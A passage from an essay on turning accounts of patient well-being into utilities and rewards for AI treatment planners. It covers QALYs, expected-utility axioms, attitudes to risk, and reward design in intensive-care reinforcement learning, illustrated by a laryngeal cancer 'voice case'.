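Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good general-purpose assistant stays uncertain about what the person values. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values develop without manipulating the person, and it may refuse to help them harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system should help set these standards.

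Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The voice case is narrow, with just two options, but giving up one's voice for a better chance of living is a very sharp dilemma. So a narrow task doesn't justify a single score unless the designer also knows that this patient is willing to make the trade.

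I think much of the case for preferences survives. Preferences come from deeper values, but that doesn't show that something other than getting what one wants is good for a person, and considered preference already allows for some reflection on values. Role standards also raise the same problem as the objective list. If other people help decide what a good medical assistant does, a patient may reasonably ask why those standards should override what they want for their own life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences.

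Their argument is strongest as a guide to how a planner should behave. For example, an assistant's duty to explain a hard choice honestly doesn't depend on which treatment scores higher. But to rank treatments, the planner needs some account of what is good for the patient, and the role of assistant doesn't provide one.

### Narrow and broad remits

A planner that only chooses between surgery and radiation cannot sedate the patient or simulate a happier life, so the main danger is that it ranks the two treatments wrongly. Considered preference is the best choice here because the question is specific and the planner can usually inform the patient and then ask which treatment they prefer. Hedonism is still useful because reports from people who live without a larynx can correct a patient's fears about how it feels. A list of goods can remind the patient to consider work and friendships as well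 as survival.

The designer may not need to choose between the theories. If a year without speech is worth 0.9 of a year with it in pleasure, 0.75 on the list and 0.7 by the patient's considered preference, all three values are above two-thirds and favour surgery. When the theories disagree, I would let the considered preference decide, provided that the patient is willing to weigh speech against survival at all. The patient has to live with the result, and the information the patient received already took the other measures into account.

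The flaws in each account become much more dangerous when a planner runs someone's whole life. Maximising pleasure could lead to something like the experience machine. A planner that maximises satisfied wants can score higher by giving the person wants that are easier to satisfy. Considered preference is safer in principle, but the planner would have to predict what the person would prefer on reflection in thousands of choices, far more than the person could check.

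One advantage of a list of goods is that health, knowledge and real friendship are difficult to fake all at once. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes applies to lists too, so the planner may sacrifice anything the list leaves out. A broad planner should therefore use the list to set minimum levels and use the person's considered preferences to choose among the plans that meet them. It should also follow the standards of a good assistant, including leaving some choices to the person. The minimums would need exceptions, since someone may knowingly accept worse health for the sake of a child or a vocation.

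## Turning that account into a utility

Any account of well-being a designer adopts should at least rank whole outcomes. For most patients, ten years with normal speech ranks first, then ten years without it, then immediate death. If the planner could guarantee any of these outcomes, it would need only this ranking to pick the best one available. Broome (1993) makes this point in *Qalys* about choices that affect only one person, where it matters which option is better for them but not how much better.

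Neither treatment in the voice case is certain to work. Surgery gives a 0.6 chance of ten years without speech, and radiation gives a 0.4 chance of ten years with speech. Suppose the designer scores death 0 and ten years with speech 1. Any score between 0 and 1 for ten years without speech preserves the person's ranking of the outcomes. If that score is 0.9, surgery has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.4 for radiation. If it is 0.5, surgery's expected score is 0.3, and radiation scores higher. So the designer also has to find out how much the person prefers one outcome to another.

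### The utility theorem

The usual way to find the spacing comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from a ranking of gambles instead of a ranking of sure outcomes, and it requires that ranking to obey a few axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four, which apply to any gambles A, B and C:

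- Completeness: A is better than B, B is better than A, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is no worse than B, and B is no worse than C, then A is no worse than C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of C into both leaves A's side ahead.
- Continuity: if A beats B and B beats C, then some mixture of A and C beats B, and B beats some other mixture of A and C.

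Continuity excludes patients who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death, whatever they stood to gain. Independence is the most powerful of the four, and the reason can be seen in the voice case. Surgery gives a 0.6 chance of ten years without speech. Radiation gives a 0.4 chance of ten years with speech. Because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, this is equivalent to a 0.6 chance of a gamble with two chances in three of ten years with speech and one in three of death. Described this way, both plans include the same 0.4 chance of dying straight away. Independence lets the designer ignore that shared chance, so the patient should choose surgery if they would rather have ten years without speech for certain than take the two-in-three gamble.

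To build the utility scale, the designer picks two endpoints, say death at 0 and ten years with speech at 1. For any outcome in between, the designer looks for a gamble between the endpoints that is exactly as good as that outcome. The outcome's utility is the gamble's chance of the better endpoint. For example, if ten years without speech are exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of ten years with speech and a 0.3 chance of death, their utility is 0.7.

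To find a gamble's utility, we replace each of its outcomes with the endpoint gamble that is equally good. For example, if a coin toss leads to an outcome with utility 0.7 or one with utility 0.3, the replacement gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 of the good endpoint. The utility of the coin toss is therefore the average of the utilities of its outcomes. This is why a planner may average utilities, but not just any numbers that put the outcomes in the right order.

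The endpoints are arbitrary, and choosing others only changes the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Outcomes can also fall outside the endpoints. Suppose death is exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of ten years with speech and a 0.8 chance of ten years in agony. Then the agony has a utility of −0.25, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem applies to how good gambles are for someone as well as to which gambles they prefer. So the plan with the highest expected utility is best for a person if the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms and the designer built the utility from that ranking. But the theorem doesn't determine what the ranking is. In practice, a designer usually takes it from the person's own choices among gambles, so the resulting utility represents those choices and may not measure well-being.

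### People who break the axioms

The patient in the previous section who could not rank the two treatments, even after one improved slightly, violates completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require completeness. Most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without violating the axioms that rationality does require. On this view, the patient's indecision can be rational, but the designer still has several utilities that fit the patient's preferences equally well and may favour different treatments.

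Violations of independence are more awkward, because the preferences behind them are often firm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a pair of choices that Maurice Allais studied in 1953. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

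No utilities fit both preferences. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $5 million has a utility of 1 and $1 million has a utility of x. The first preference requires x to be greater than 0.89x + 0.10, so x must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The second requires 0.10 to be greater than 0.11x, so x must be below 10/11. Researchers have found the same pattern in choices about healthcare. A patient with these preferences might choose ten years without speech for certain over the two-in-three gamble, yet choose radiation over surgery because neither treatment offers the certainty that made the first option attractive.

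### Amanda's two answers

Calculating QALYs requires a quality weight for each state of health, which measures how much a year in that state counts, with full health at 1. Two common methods derive the weight from a patient's preferences. In a time trade-off, the designer asks the patient how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in a state of poor health. In a standard gamble, the designer asks what chance of ten healthy years, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as ten years in the poor state for certain.

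Broome uses an imaginary patient called Amanda to show that the methods can disagree even when the patient answers both questions perfectly. Amanda doesn't discount, so a year of her life counts the same whenever it comes.

| Method | What Amanda finds exactly as good as ten years in the poor state | Weight it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | Five healthy years | 0.5 |
| Standard gamble | A 0.71 chance of ten healthy years, otherwise immediate death | 0.71 |

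Amanda's answers are consistent if her utility is the square root of her QALYs. Ten years in the poor state are worth five QALYs to her, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. Ten healthy years have a utility of about 3.16, and 0.71 × 3.16 is also about 2.24. She obeys all four axioms but is risk-averse about QALYs, so she will accept fewer of them on average in return for more certainty.

The correct weight is 0.5, because Amanda is indifferent between ten years in the poor state and five healthy years. A weight of 0.71 would count those ten years as 7.1 healthy years, which implies that she would refuse to exchange them for six. In fact, she would gladly make that exchange. Broome writes that multiplying her years by 0.71 would not give "the quantity of anything".

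The standard gamble gives the right weight only if the patient is risk-neutral about QALYs, and the time trade-off does so only if the patient doesn't discount future years. Suppose Amanda counted each year 10% less than the one before. With the same weight of 0.5, she would exchange ten years in the poor state for only about 3.7 healthy ones, since the healthy years would all come early. The designer would then record a weight of 0.37.

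Broome thinks the two assumptions are about equally implausible. He mentions one study suggesting that people are risk-neutral on average, but finds the evidence too slight to rely on. He is also puzzled by how attached medical decision theorists are to the standard gamble. In one example, researchers asked people to rate states of health directly on a scale from 0 to 100, then converted the ratings into the answers they believed a standard gamble would have produced. Direct ratings depend on neither assumption, though they depend on people being able to judge amounts of good.

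Amanda's 0.71 is still a valid utility for one whole outcome, ten years in the poor state, on a scale from immediate death to ten healthy years. It is wrong only when a designer uses it as a weight for each year.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Amanda's utility represents her choices, but it may not measure how good each outcome is for her. Daniel Bernoulli held in 1738 that a rational person chooses the gamble with the greatest expectation of good for her. Harsanyi took a similar view. If they are right, choices among gambles reveal amounts of good as well as their order, and a planner that copies a rational patient's choices also maximises her expected well-being.

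The hypothesis implies that ten years in the poor state are 0.71 times as good for Amanda as ten healthy years. Broome finds this hard to believe. The ten poor years are exactly as good as five healthy ones, and Amanda doesn't discount, so it is more natural to think they are half as good as ten healthy ones. She demands a chance of 0.71 instead of 0.5 because she dislikes gambling with her own good.

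Broome admits that her preferences don't force this conclusion. A defender of Bernoulli can say that going from no more years to five is a bigger benefit than going from five to ten. Five healthy years would then be 0.71 times as good as ten, and so would ten years in the poor state. Broome's other patient, Basil, is risk-neutral and is indifferent between ten years in a poor state and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. Even so, on the conventional view that preferences reveal only the order of good, his indifference doesn't show that ten healthy years are twice as good for him as ten in the poor state.

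To get amounts of good, Broome adds the ethical assumptions that a life's goodness is the total of the good in each of its years, and that a year's goodness depends only on its quality. If these hold, and if Amanda's choices between sure outcomes reflect the good in each year, her good is proportional to her QALYs. Broome offers the assumptions as rough first approximations, and notes that they give no value to having good spread evenly over a life. A designer who rejects them can reasonably prefer Bernoulli's reading of Amanda.

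Bernoulli's hypothesis is not a reason to use the standard gamble for quality weights, though people sometimes treat it as one. If the hypothesis is true, Amanda's good is the square root of her QALYs, and her weight for the poor state is still 0.5.

The hypothesis affects what a planner should do for Amanda. Suppose she can have either ten years in the poor state for certain, or a gamble with a 0.6 chance of ten healthy years and a 0.4 chance of death. The gamble offers an average of six QALYs and the sure option offers five. Amanda turns the gamble down because its expected utility is 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90, while the sure option's is 2.24. On Bernoulli's view, the sure option contains more expected good. On Broome's reading, it contains less, and a planner that chooses it for her respects her caution but gives up some of her expected good.

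### Can such a utility measure well-being?

A fierce argument about this began with Harsanyi's work on whole societies. He proved that if each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking all obey the axioms, and the overall ranking favours whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, then the overall ranking follows a sum of individual utilities. He took this to be a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. A planner for one person doesn't need to add up different people's utilities, but it does depend on treating utility as a measure of well-being, as Harsanyi did.

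The economist Amartya Sen objected to that step. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) explain his point in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, a person's utility and their well-being may rank every outcome in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between outcomes. Utilities derived from choices between gambles help to predict choices under uncertainty, but the axioms don't establish that they are the right numbers to use when discussing welfare.

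John Weymark's version of the criticism concerns the choice of scale. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) says the criticism rests on the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that its axioms concern only an order of gambles. Any transformation that keeps the order then represents the person equally well. On Amanda's scale from 0 to 1, the poor state has a utility of 0.71. Squaring each utility gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which matches her QALYs. The squared numbers could describe the same choices, as long as one took square roots before averaging. Weymark grants that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he still finds no compelling reason to treat its numbers as amounts of good.

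This objection shouldn't matter much for choosing a plan. The planner takes averages, so it needs the scale on which averages match Amanda's ranking of gambles. If it averaged the squared numbers, it would choose gambles that she would refuse. The objection does matter when someone uses the scale for more than ranking gambles, for instance to tell Amanda that one treatment will make her life 40% better.

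The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" had no settled meaning when it came to amounts. She imagines a team moving cubic packages. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary talk about size settles which cube is bigger but not which of these meanings is correct, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses a meaning.

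Greaves thinks Harsanyi was likewise entitled to pick the scale that comes from gambles. In her view, he was making a vague word more precise, so Sen was wrong to complain that he had failed to prove a substantive claim. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Sen would answer that the amounts are real and that we know them by introspection. Greaves replies that feeling sure a word has a definite meaning doesn't give it one. Her example is a person who insists that there must be an answer to whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg". She also rejects the opposite demand, that every meaningful quantity have its own measurement procedure, because even mass in physics would fail it.

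Greaves's argument would be weaker if some other scale of well-being were clearly better. She considers counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. Either scale might fail to track how much a change matters to a person. There might be many tiny steps between two levels near the top of the scale and few between two levels lower down, even if both changes matter equally. A scale built from gambles at least reflects how much each difference matters when something is at stake. But Greaves presents her conclusion about the word as tentative. Her defence shows that someone who speaks of amounts of well-being should say which scale they are using, but it doesn't show that Broome's reading of Amanda is mistaken.

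Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi differently. They start with an observer who already adds up people's welfare, and suppose that this observer's ranking can be extended to gambles in line with the axioms. They then prove that the welfare numbers must have the same spacing as the utilities from gambles. Greaves objects that the proof presupposes a definite measure of welfare, which she doubts exists. The proof also doesn't help a designer with a single patient, because it requires adding up the welfare of at least two people.

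### The voice case with a quality weight of 0.6

Suppose this patient, in a time trade-off, values ten years without speech the same as six years with it, and doesn't discount future years. Life without speech then has a quality weight of 0.6, so surviving surgery is worth six QALYs and surviving radiation is worth ten.

| Attitude to risk | Surgery | Radiation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral about QALYs | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Radiation |
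| Utility is the square root of QALYs | 0.6 × √6 ≈ 1.47 | 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26 | Surgery |

The survival rates and the patient's view of speech are the same in both rows. Taking the square root shrinks the gap between six and ten QALYs relative to the gap between zero and six, so staying alive matters more compared with keeping one's speech. The cautious patient values radiation the same as a certain 1.6 healthy years, and surgery the same as a certain 2.16.

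Modest caution is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose utility is QALYs raised to some power, where a power of 1 is risk-neutral and a power of 0.5 is the square root. At a quality weight of 0.6, any positive power below about 0.79 favours surgery. The square root also lowers the two-thirds threshold that decided the case in the previous section, so surgery is better whenever a year without speech is worth more than four-ninths (about 0.44) of a year with it.

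A designer who mixes the two methods of measurement can easily get the patient's caution wrong. The cautious patient would give about 0.77 in a standard gamble, the square root of 0.6. A planner that used 0.77 as a quality weight and maximised expected QALYs would score surgery at about 4.6 and radiation at 4. It would choose surgery, as this patient wants, but only because survivors of either treatment live exactly ten years. If the choice were between seven healthy years and ten years without speech, both certain, the planner would count the ten years as 7.7 QALYs and pick them, although the patient would rather have the seven. Taking the square root of QALYs based on the 0.77 would also be wrong, because it would count the patient's caution twice.

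A planner that adds up yearly rewards is risk-neutral about the total. To make it cautious, the designer can track the QALYs accumulated so far as part of the state and give a single reward at death, equal to the square root of the final total.

### Whose attitude to risk

Somebody has to decide which row of the table the planner uses. Clatterbuck and colleagues study this question for AI agents that act on a user's behalf with little supervision. They contrast proxy agents, which copy the user's attitude to risk, with off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or restricts. They also borrow three views from the philosopher Johanna Thoma about which attitude people should use when they take risks for others. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt the other person's attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude is acceptable, including the decision-maker's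 own. On the third view, a particular attitude is required, regardless of either person's own attitude.

The choice will often matter, because most people are not risk-neutral about money. In the experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. Their caution about money doesn't show how they feel about risking years of life, but it does make risk-neutrality a poor guess about any particular patient.

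The case for copying the person's attitude to risk is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly stakes the whole pension on a wild bet and wins. If the saver is cautious only as a way to get money, they have lost nothing, but if they also value not having their future gambled with, the adviser has taken something from them. Many patients would presumably feel the same way about a reckless treatment that happened to work. The patient also bears the result, so a planner that overrides their attitude to risk for their own good is being paternalistic.

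One argument against copying a person's caution is that it may serve their goals poorly. Someone who always picks the safest investment will very probably retire with much less money. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it once but accept a hundred of them. This makes sense because a hundred such bets gain $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. A planner that refused each of the hundred bets because the person would refuse a single one would serve them badly.

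This argument is very weak in the voice case, because the patient has cancer of the larynx once and can't make up for a bad result with ninety-nine good ones. It is much stronger for a planner that makes many small decisions about someone's health. Such a planner should apply the person's caution to their whole expected life, not to each decision separately.

Copying a person's attitude to risk also raises practical problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that detailed measurements of risk attitudes vary with the method and context, so the planner may end up copying an artefact of the questionnaire. Some attitudes are also unreasonable, like that of a driver who wants an autonomous car to cut across lanes of traffic. For such cases, Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss deference with guardrails, under which the planner copies the person's attitude except where it is unreasonable. And if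 the patient chooses as people do in Allais's problem, no utility will reproduce their choices. The designer must then use a different rule, such as one that gives extra weight to worse outcomes, or help the patient reconsider their choices.

For a single informed patient facing one grave choice, deference still seems the best policy, because no record shows how much risk of death a person ought to accept to keep their voice. Financial advisers, by comparison, have long records of which strategies make people richer. The planner can ask the patient directly about the two-in-three gamble, explain that it is equivalent to the real choice if independence holds, and see whether the patient's answers agree.

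When the patient is unconscious and nobody knows their attitude to risk, the planner needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She says a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in a car with broken seatbelts, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats exposing people to losses as worse than depriving them of gains, and so assumes a strong kind of risk aversion from the start.

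In the voice case, caution favours surgery, and a patient who survives it permanently loses normal speech. If the patient would in fact have been risk-neutral, with a quality weight of 0.6, they have lost their voice because the default was more cautious than they would have been. The result also depends on how much caution counts as reasonable. If the square root is the limit, the default leads to surgery at any weight above 0.44. If the fourth root is still reasonable, it leads to surgery at any weight above about 0.2, even for a patient who would accept three years with speech in place of ten without it.

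## Writing health as a reward over time

For a voice patient with a quality weight of 0.6, the designer can write a reward of 1 for each year with speech, 0.6 for each year without it and 0 after death. On average, these rewards add up to 3.6 QALYs for surgery and 4 for radiation, the same as before.

A planner that adds up a health score at every step and averages over chances is therefore a QALY maximiser, even if its designer has never heard of QALYs. Without discounting, it picks the policy with the highest

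E[ q(s₁) + q(s₂) + q(s₃) + … ]

where q(s₁) is the health score of the patient's state at the first step, q(s₂) at the second and so on. With a discount factor, it maximises discounted QALYs.

The zero point matters when the designer scores each year rather than each whole plan, because adding a constant to every year's score favours plans with more years. Suppose the designer scores a year with speech at 2 and a year without it at 1.6. The gap is still 0.4, but surgery now scores 9.6 and radiation 8, so the planner switches to surgery. Broome sets zero at a quality of life so poor that the person would be indifferent between living the extra year and not living it.

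### The conditions behind the sum

Adding up health scores represents some people's preferences and misrepresents others'. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein worked out in 1980 what a person must be like for the sum to fit, at least for lives spent in one constant state of health. Besides the utility axioms, they gave three conditions, which Bleichrodt and Johannesson, in *The Validity of QALYs*, set out:

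- Utility independence: the person's choices between gambles over health don't depend on how long they would live, and their choices between gambles over length of life don't depend on their state of health.
- Constant proportional trade-off: the share of their life they would give up for better health is the same however long that life is. Someone who would swap ten years without speech for six with it would also swap thirty for eighteen.
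- Risk neutrality over life years: in a given state of health, only the average number of years matters to them. An even chance of ten years or immediate death is as good as five years for certain.

If utility independence and constant proportional trade-off hold, a standard gamble or a time trade-off gives the same weight whether the designer asks about ten years or thirty. Together, the two conditions also imply that the person's utility is (quality weight × years)ʳ, where the power r reflects their attitude to risk. Amanda and the cautious voice patient both have an r of one half, but a planner that adds up yearly scores assumes that r is 1.

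Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that risk neutrality does nearly all the work. Suppose someone is risk-neutral about years of life in every state of health. If we plot their utility against years for any one state, we get a straight line:

U = C + V × T

where T is the number of years, V is the slope for that state and C is the height at which the line starts. With zero years left to live, it makes no difference which state of health one would have spent them in, so the lines for all states start at the same height. A utility scale has no fixed zero, so we can call that height 0. What remains is U = V × T, a quality weight multiplied by a number of years.

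If a patient is risk neutral in every state of health, utility independence and constant proportional trade-off follow. A designer who wants to know whether a health sum suits a patient can therefore start by checking for risk neutrality in each state. Evidence against either of the other two conditions is also evidence against risk neutrality.

### How people answer

Most people are not risk neutral about years of life. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, cite a study of testicular cancer patients in which the median patient judged four healthy years for certain to be as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of ten healthy years and a 50% chance of death. A risk-neutral patient would have required five certain years. If the median patient's utility is a power function of years lived, the exponent is about 0.76.

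That is just below 0.79, the point at which the right choice in the voice case switches to surgery. A planner that adds up QALYs would therefore wrongly choose radiation for a patient with a quality weight of 0.6 and this ordinary degree of caution.

Another possible explanation for the answers is that the cancer patients value each year equally but give too little weight to the chance of a good result. Someone who treats an even chance as if it were 0.4 would give the same answer, since 0.4 × 10 = 4.

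Bleichrodt and Pinto designed an experiment to get around this. They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having one of two diseases, A or B, with equal probability. One treatment gave 55 more years of life under disease A and zero under B. Another gave only 45 years under A, and the student had to say how many years under B would make up for the difference. The researchers then replaced the zero with the student's answer and asked again, six times in all. Each new answer compensates for the same loss of ten years under A, so each increase in years under B is worth the same to the student, even if they misjudge probabilities.

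The median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. The first 2.3 years were therefore worth about as much as the 5.3 years between 17.3 and 22.6. About 59% of the students valued additional years less and less, and 27% valued them roughly equally. In a second experiment, 32 students imagined living with back pain or migraine, and at least three-quarters valued additional years less and less. The median powers fitted to the answers ranged from 0.72 to 0.77, close to the cancer patients' 0.76.

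Constant proportional trade-off has better empirical support. Bleichrodt and Johannesson asked 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam time trade-off questions about living with back pain or rheumatism for ten years and for thirty. For the more severe state, the average weights were 0.590 and 0.589. Only 23% of students gave exactly the same weight for both durations, but the rest were about as likely to give a higher weight for the longer duration as a lower one.

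Allowing for imprecise answers raises that 23% to 90%, but most of the increase comes from a margin of 0.075 either way that the researchers assigned to students who hadn't given a range of their own. Without that margin, the figure is 37%. The averages are better evidence, particularly because they also matched between groups of students who had answered about different durations and couldn't simply have repeated an earlier percentage.

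The evidence on utility independence is mixed. In the same study, the average standard-gamble weight for the milder state fell from about 0.90 over ten years to 0.85 over thirty, as if the same illness removed a larger share of the value of a longer life. Bleichrodt and Pinto tested the other half of the condition, whether people value length of life differently in different states of health. They found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons, though their sample was small.

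The participants were mostly healthy students answering hypothetical questions, so the results don't show how a particular patient feels. But they suggest that a planner should not assume by default that a person is risk-neutral, and that a weight measured over ten years needs checking before the planner applies it to thirty.

### A weight from the wrong question

When a patient isn't risk-neutral, the standard-gamble answer equals the quality weight raised to the power r. The cautious voice patient, whose weight is 0.6, therefore answers about 0.775. A planner that uses this answer as a yearly weight values ten years without speech at 7.75 QALYs and wrongly prefers them to seven healthy years.

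The planner makes the same mistake whenever the healthy alternative lasts between 6 and 7.75 years. These choices involve no uncertainty, so the patient's caution should not affect them.

The students' answers show a similar gap. For ten years in the more severe state, they gave an average weight of 0.59 in the time trade-off and 0.70 in the standard gamble. A planner using 0.70 would choose those ten years over 6.5 healthy ones, although the average time trade-off answer makes them worth only 5.9 healthy years. The planner can avoid this error by using the time trade-off weight for each year, corrected for any discounting, and applying the patient's caution once, to the total.

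### Lives in which health changes

The conditions so far apply to a single state of health that lasts until death. That covers the voice case, where survivors of either treatment live ten years with no change in their health. But most illnesses get better or worse, so the planner has to add up different scores for different years.

Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs under a General Rank Dependent Utility Model*, proved that an undiscounted sum over periods fits the preferences of someone who obeys the utility axioms only if those preferences meet two further conditions. Additive independence requires that only the probability of each health state in each period matters, not how those states are combined across periods. Symmetry requires that the order of the periods doesn't matter.

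*Life-cycle preferences over consumption and health* (Bleichrodt and Quiggin, 1999) gives an example that shows how strong an assumption additive independence is. A person faces two periods, each either good (good health and $20,000 to spend) or bad (bad health and $5,000 to spend), and can choose between two gambles.

| Gamble | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Good, then good | Bad, then bad |
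| Mixed | Good, then bad | Bad, then good |

Both gambles give each period an even chance of being good, so a planner that adds up scores must rate them equally. But many people would prefer one over the other. Someone who hates ups and downs may prefer the all-or-nothing gamble, while someone who dreads two bad periods in a row may prefer the mixed one. No scores for good and bad periods can represent either preference.

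Even without uncertainty, adding up yearly scores requires what economists call strong separability, which means that how a person ranks the possible health states for one group of years must not depend on their health in the other years. Broome calls this the "most dubious condition" behind discounted QALYs. Suppose a patient's great ambition is to write a book that needs five healthy years. Four healthy years produce an unfinished manuscript, so the fifth is worth far more if it follows the other four than if it stands alone. A planner that gives each healthy year the same score misses this difference.

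As with the week's rest after a year of hard work, the designer can add the missing history to the state, here the progress of the book. This only works for dependencies the designer knows about, though. A planner that manages a week of treatment may need to track few of them, but one that plans decades would need to track a great many, and each one makes the problem larger.

Symmetry fails under discounting, which always favors having the better year first. If two courses contain the same years, a discounting planner ranks the one in which the patient's health declines above the one in which it improves. Some people would choose the reverse to get the worst over with, and a discount factor below 1 can't represent that preference.

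Discounting can account for some of the caution people show about length of life. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that someone who is risk-neutral about discounted years will be risk-averse about actual years, because later years count for less. The median answer among cancer patients is consistent with someone who counts each year about 8% less than the one before and is risk-neutral about discounted years.

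If the patient in the voice case discounts at that rate and still finds ten years without speech as good as six with it, the designer has to recalculate the quality weight, because the six healthy years all come early. The corrected weight is about 0.69, just above the two-thirds at which surgery becomes the better choice. So the patient's answers favour surgery whether the designer attributes the caution to risk or to discounting.

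The designer can tell whether someone discounts future health or is only cautious about risk by asking them about outcomes that are certain but come at different dates. Someone who discounts would postpone a year of illness if they could, while someone who is only cautious about risk wouldn't care when it came.

### Rewards in intensive care

Hospitals record patients' vital signs and treatments every hour or so, and researchers use these records to train programs that recommend treatment. In this method, called offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from past cases which actions lead to high reward, without trying anything on a patient. The designers usually write the reward by hand instead of asking patients for quality weights.

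The simplest reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if they die. It treats all survivors alike, so it has the same problem as counting years in the voice case. It also gives the program very little to learn from, because the program receives only one number after dozens or hundreds of decisions. Designers can instead reward stable vital signs hour by hour, and many combine the two.

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, designed a composite reward for setting mechanical ventilators, the machines that breathe for critically ill patients. They trained and tested their programs on records of 12,572 patients. The reward for each hour has three parts:

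- up to 1 point for keeping seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, within safe ranges chosen with doctors;
- a penalty of 1 point, so that the program gains nothing by keeping a stable patient on the machine;
- a bonus for ventilator-free days, roughly the number of days in the first month that the patient spends alive and off the ventilator.

With the new reward, the program's estimates of each patient's future reward had a correlation of 0.37 with how well the patient's measurements stayed in the safe ranges. When the reward was based on survival alone, the correlation was −0.04. Adding the safe ranges to the ±100 for survival raised it only to 0.04, because the large final reward outweighed the small hourly ones. Under all three rewards, estimates tended to be higher for patients who spent less time on the machine, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.33.

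A survival reward favoured short ventilation about as well, but it taught the program nothing about keeping the patient stable in the meantime. This is partly by construction, since the reward that did well included the safe ranges. The correlations show that the program learned what its designers asked for, but not that patients would do better, and the whole study used past records.

Composite rewards also bring back the problem of the zero point. Suppose a patient's measurements earn 0.7 points an hour, so each hour on the ventilator loses them 0.3 points after the penalty. Leaving out discounting, a patient who dies on the machine after one day scores −7.2. A patient who recovers after twenty days loses 144 points but gets a bonus for eight ventilator-free days out of 28, which is about 137 points if the bonus has a weight of 1. If the weight is slightly lower, the early death scores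 higher than the recovery. A designer who checked only that each component of the reward made medical sense could easily miss this.

The discount factor in such a system usually has little to do with the patient's preferences. One of the programs Yousuf and colleagues trained uses 0.99 for each hourly step, so a reward a week away counts for only 18% of its value and a reward four weeks away for about 0.1%. Patients care far more than that about being alive next month. The researchers avoid a higher factor because it can make the program's estimates much less reliable when the records are sparse. They therefore give the ventilator-free bonus every hour instead of at the end, so that early decisions get some credit for a good outcome.

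Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had a language model write the reward. The model picks the important measurements for a disease and writes code for several candidate rewards. The researchers choose among these by checking, on past records, whether high total reward goes with survival, recent measurements and efficient treatment. Each hour's reward is the change in a health score, minus a penalty for treatment intensity. The health score gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks over time, which discourages long stays.

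This reward, called medR, was compared with handwritten ones on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The table gives the estimated score of the policy trained with each reward. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
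| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Vital signs and other health measures | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Composite | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Survival alone was clearly the worst of the four rewards on sepsis and ventilation. On dialysis, it nearly tied with medR, and the margins of error are so wide that the ranking means very little.

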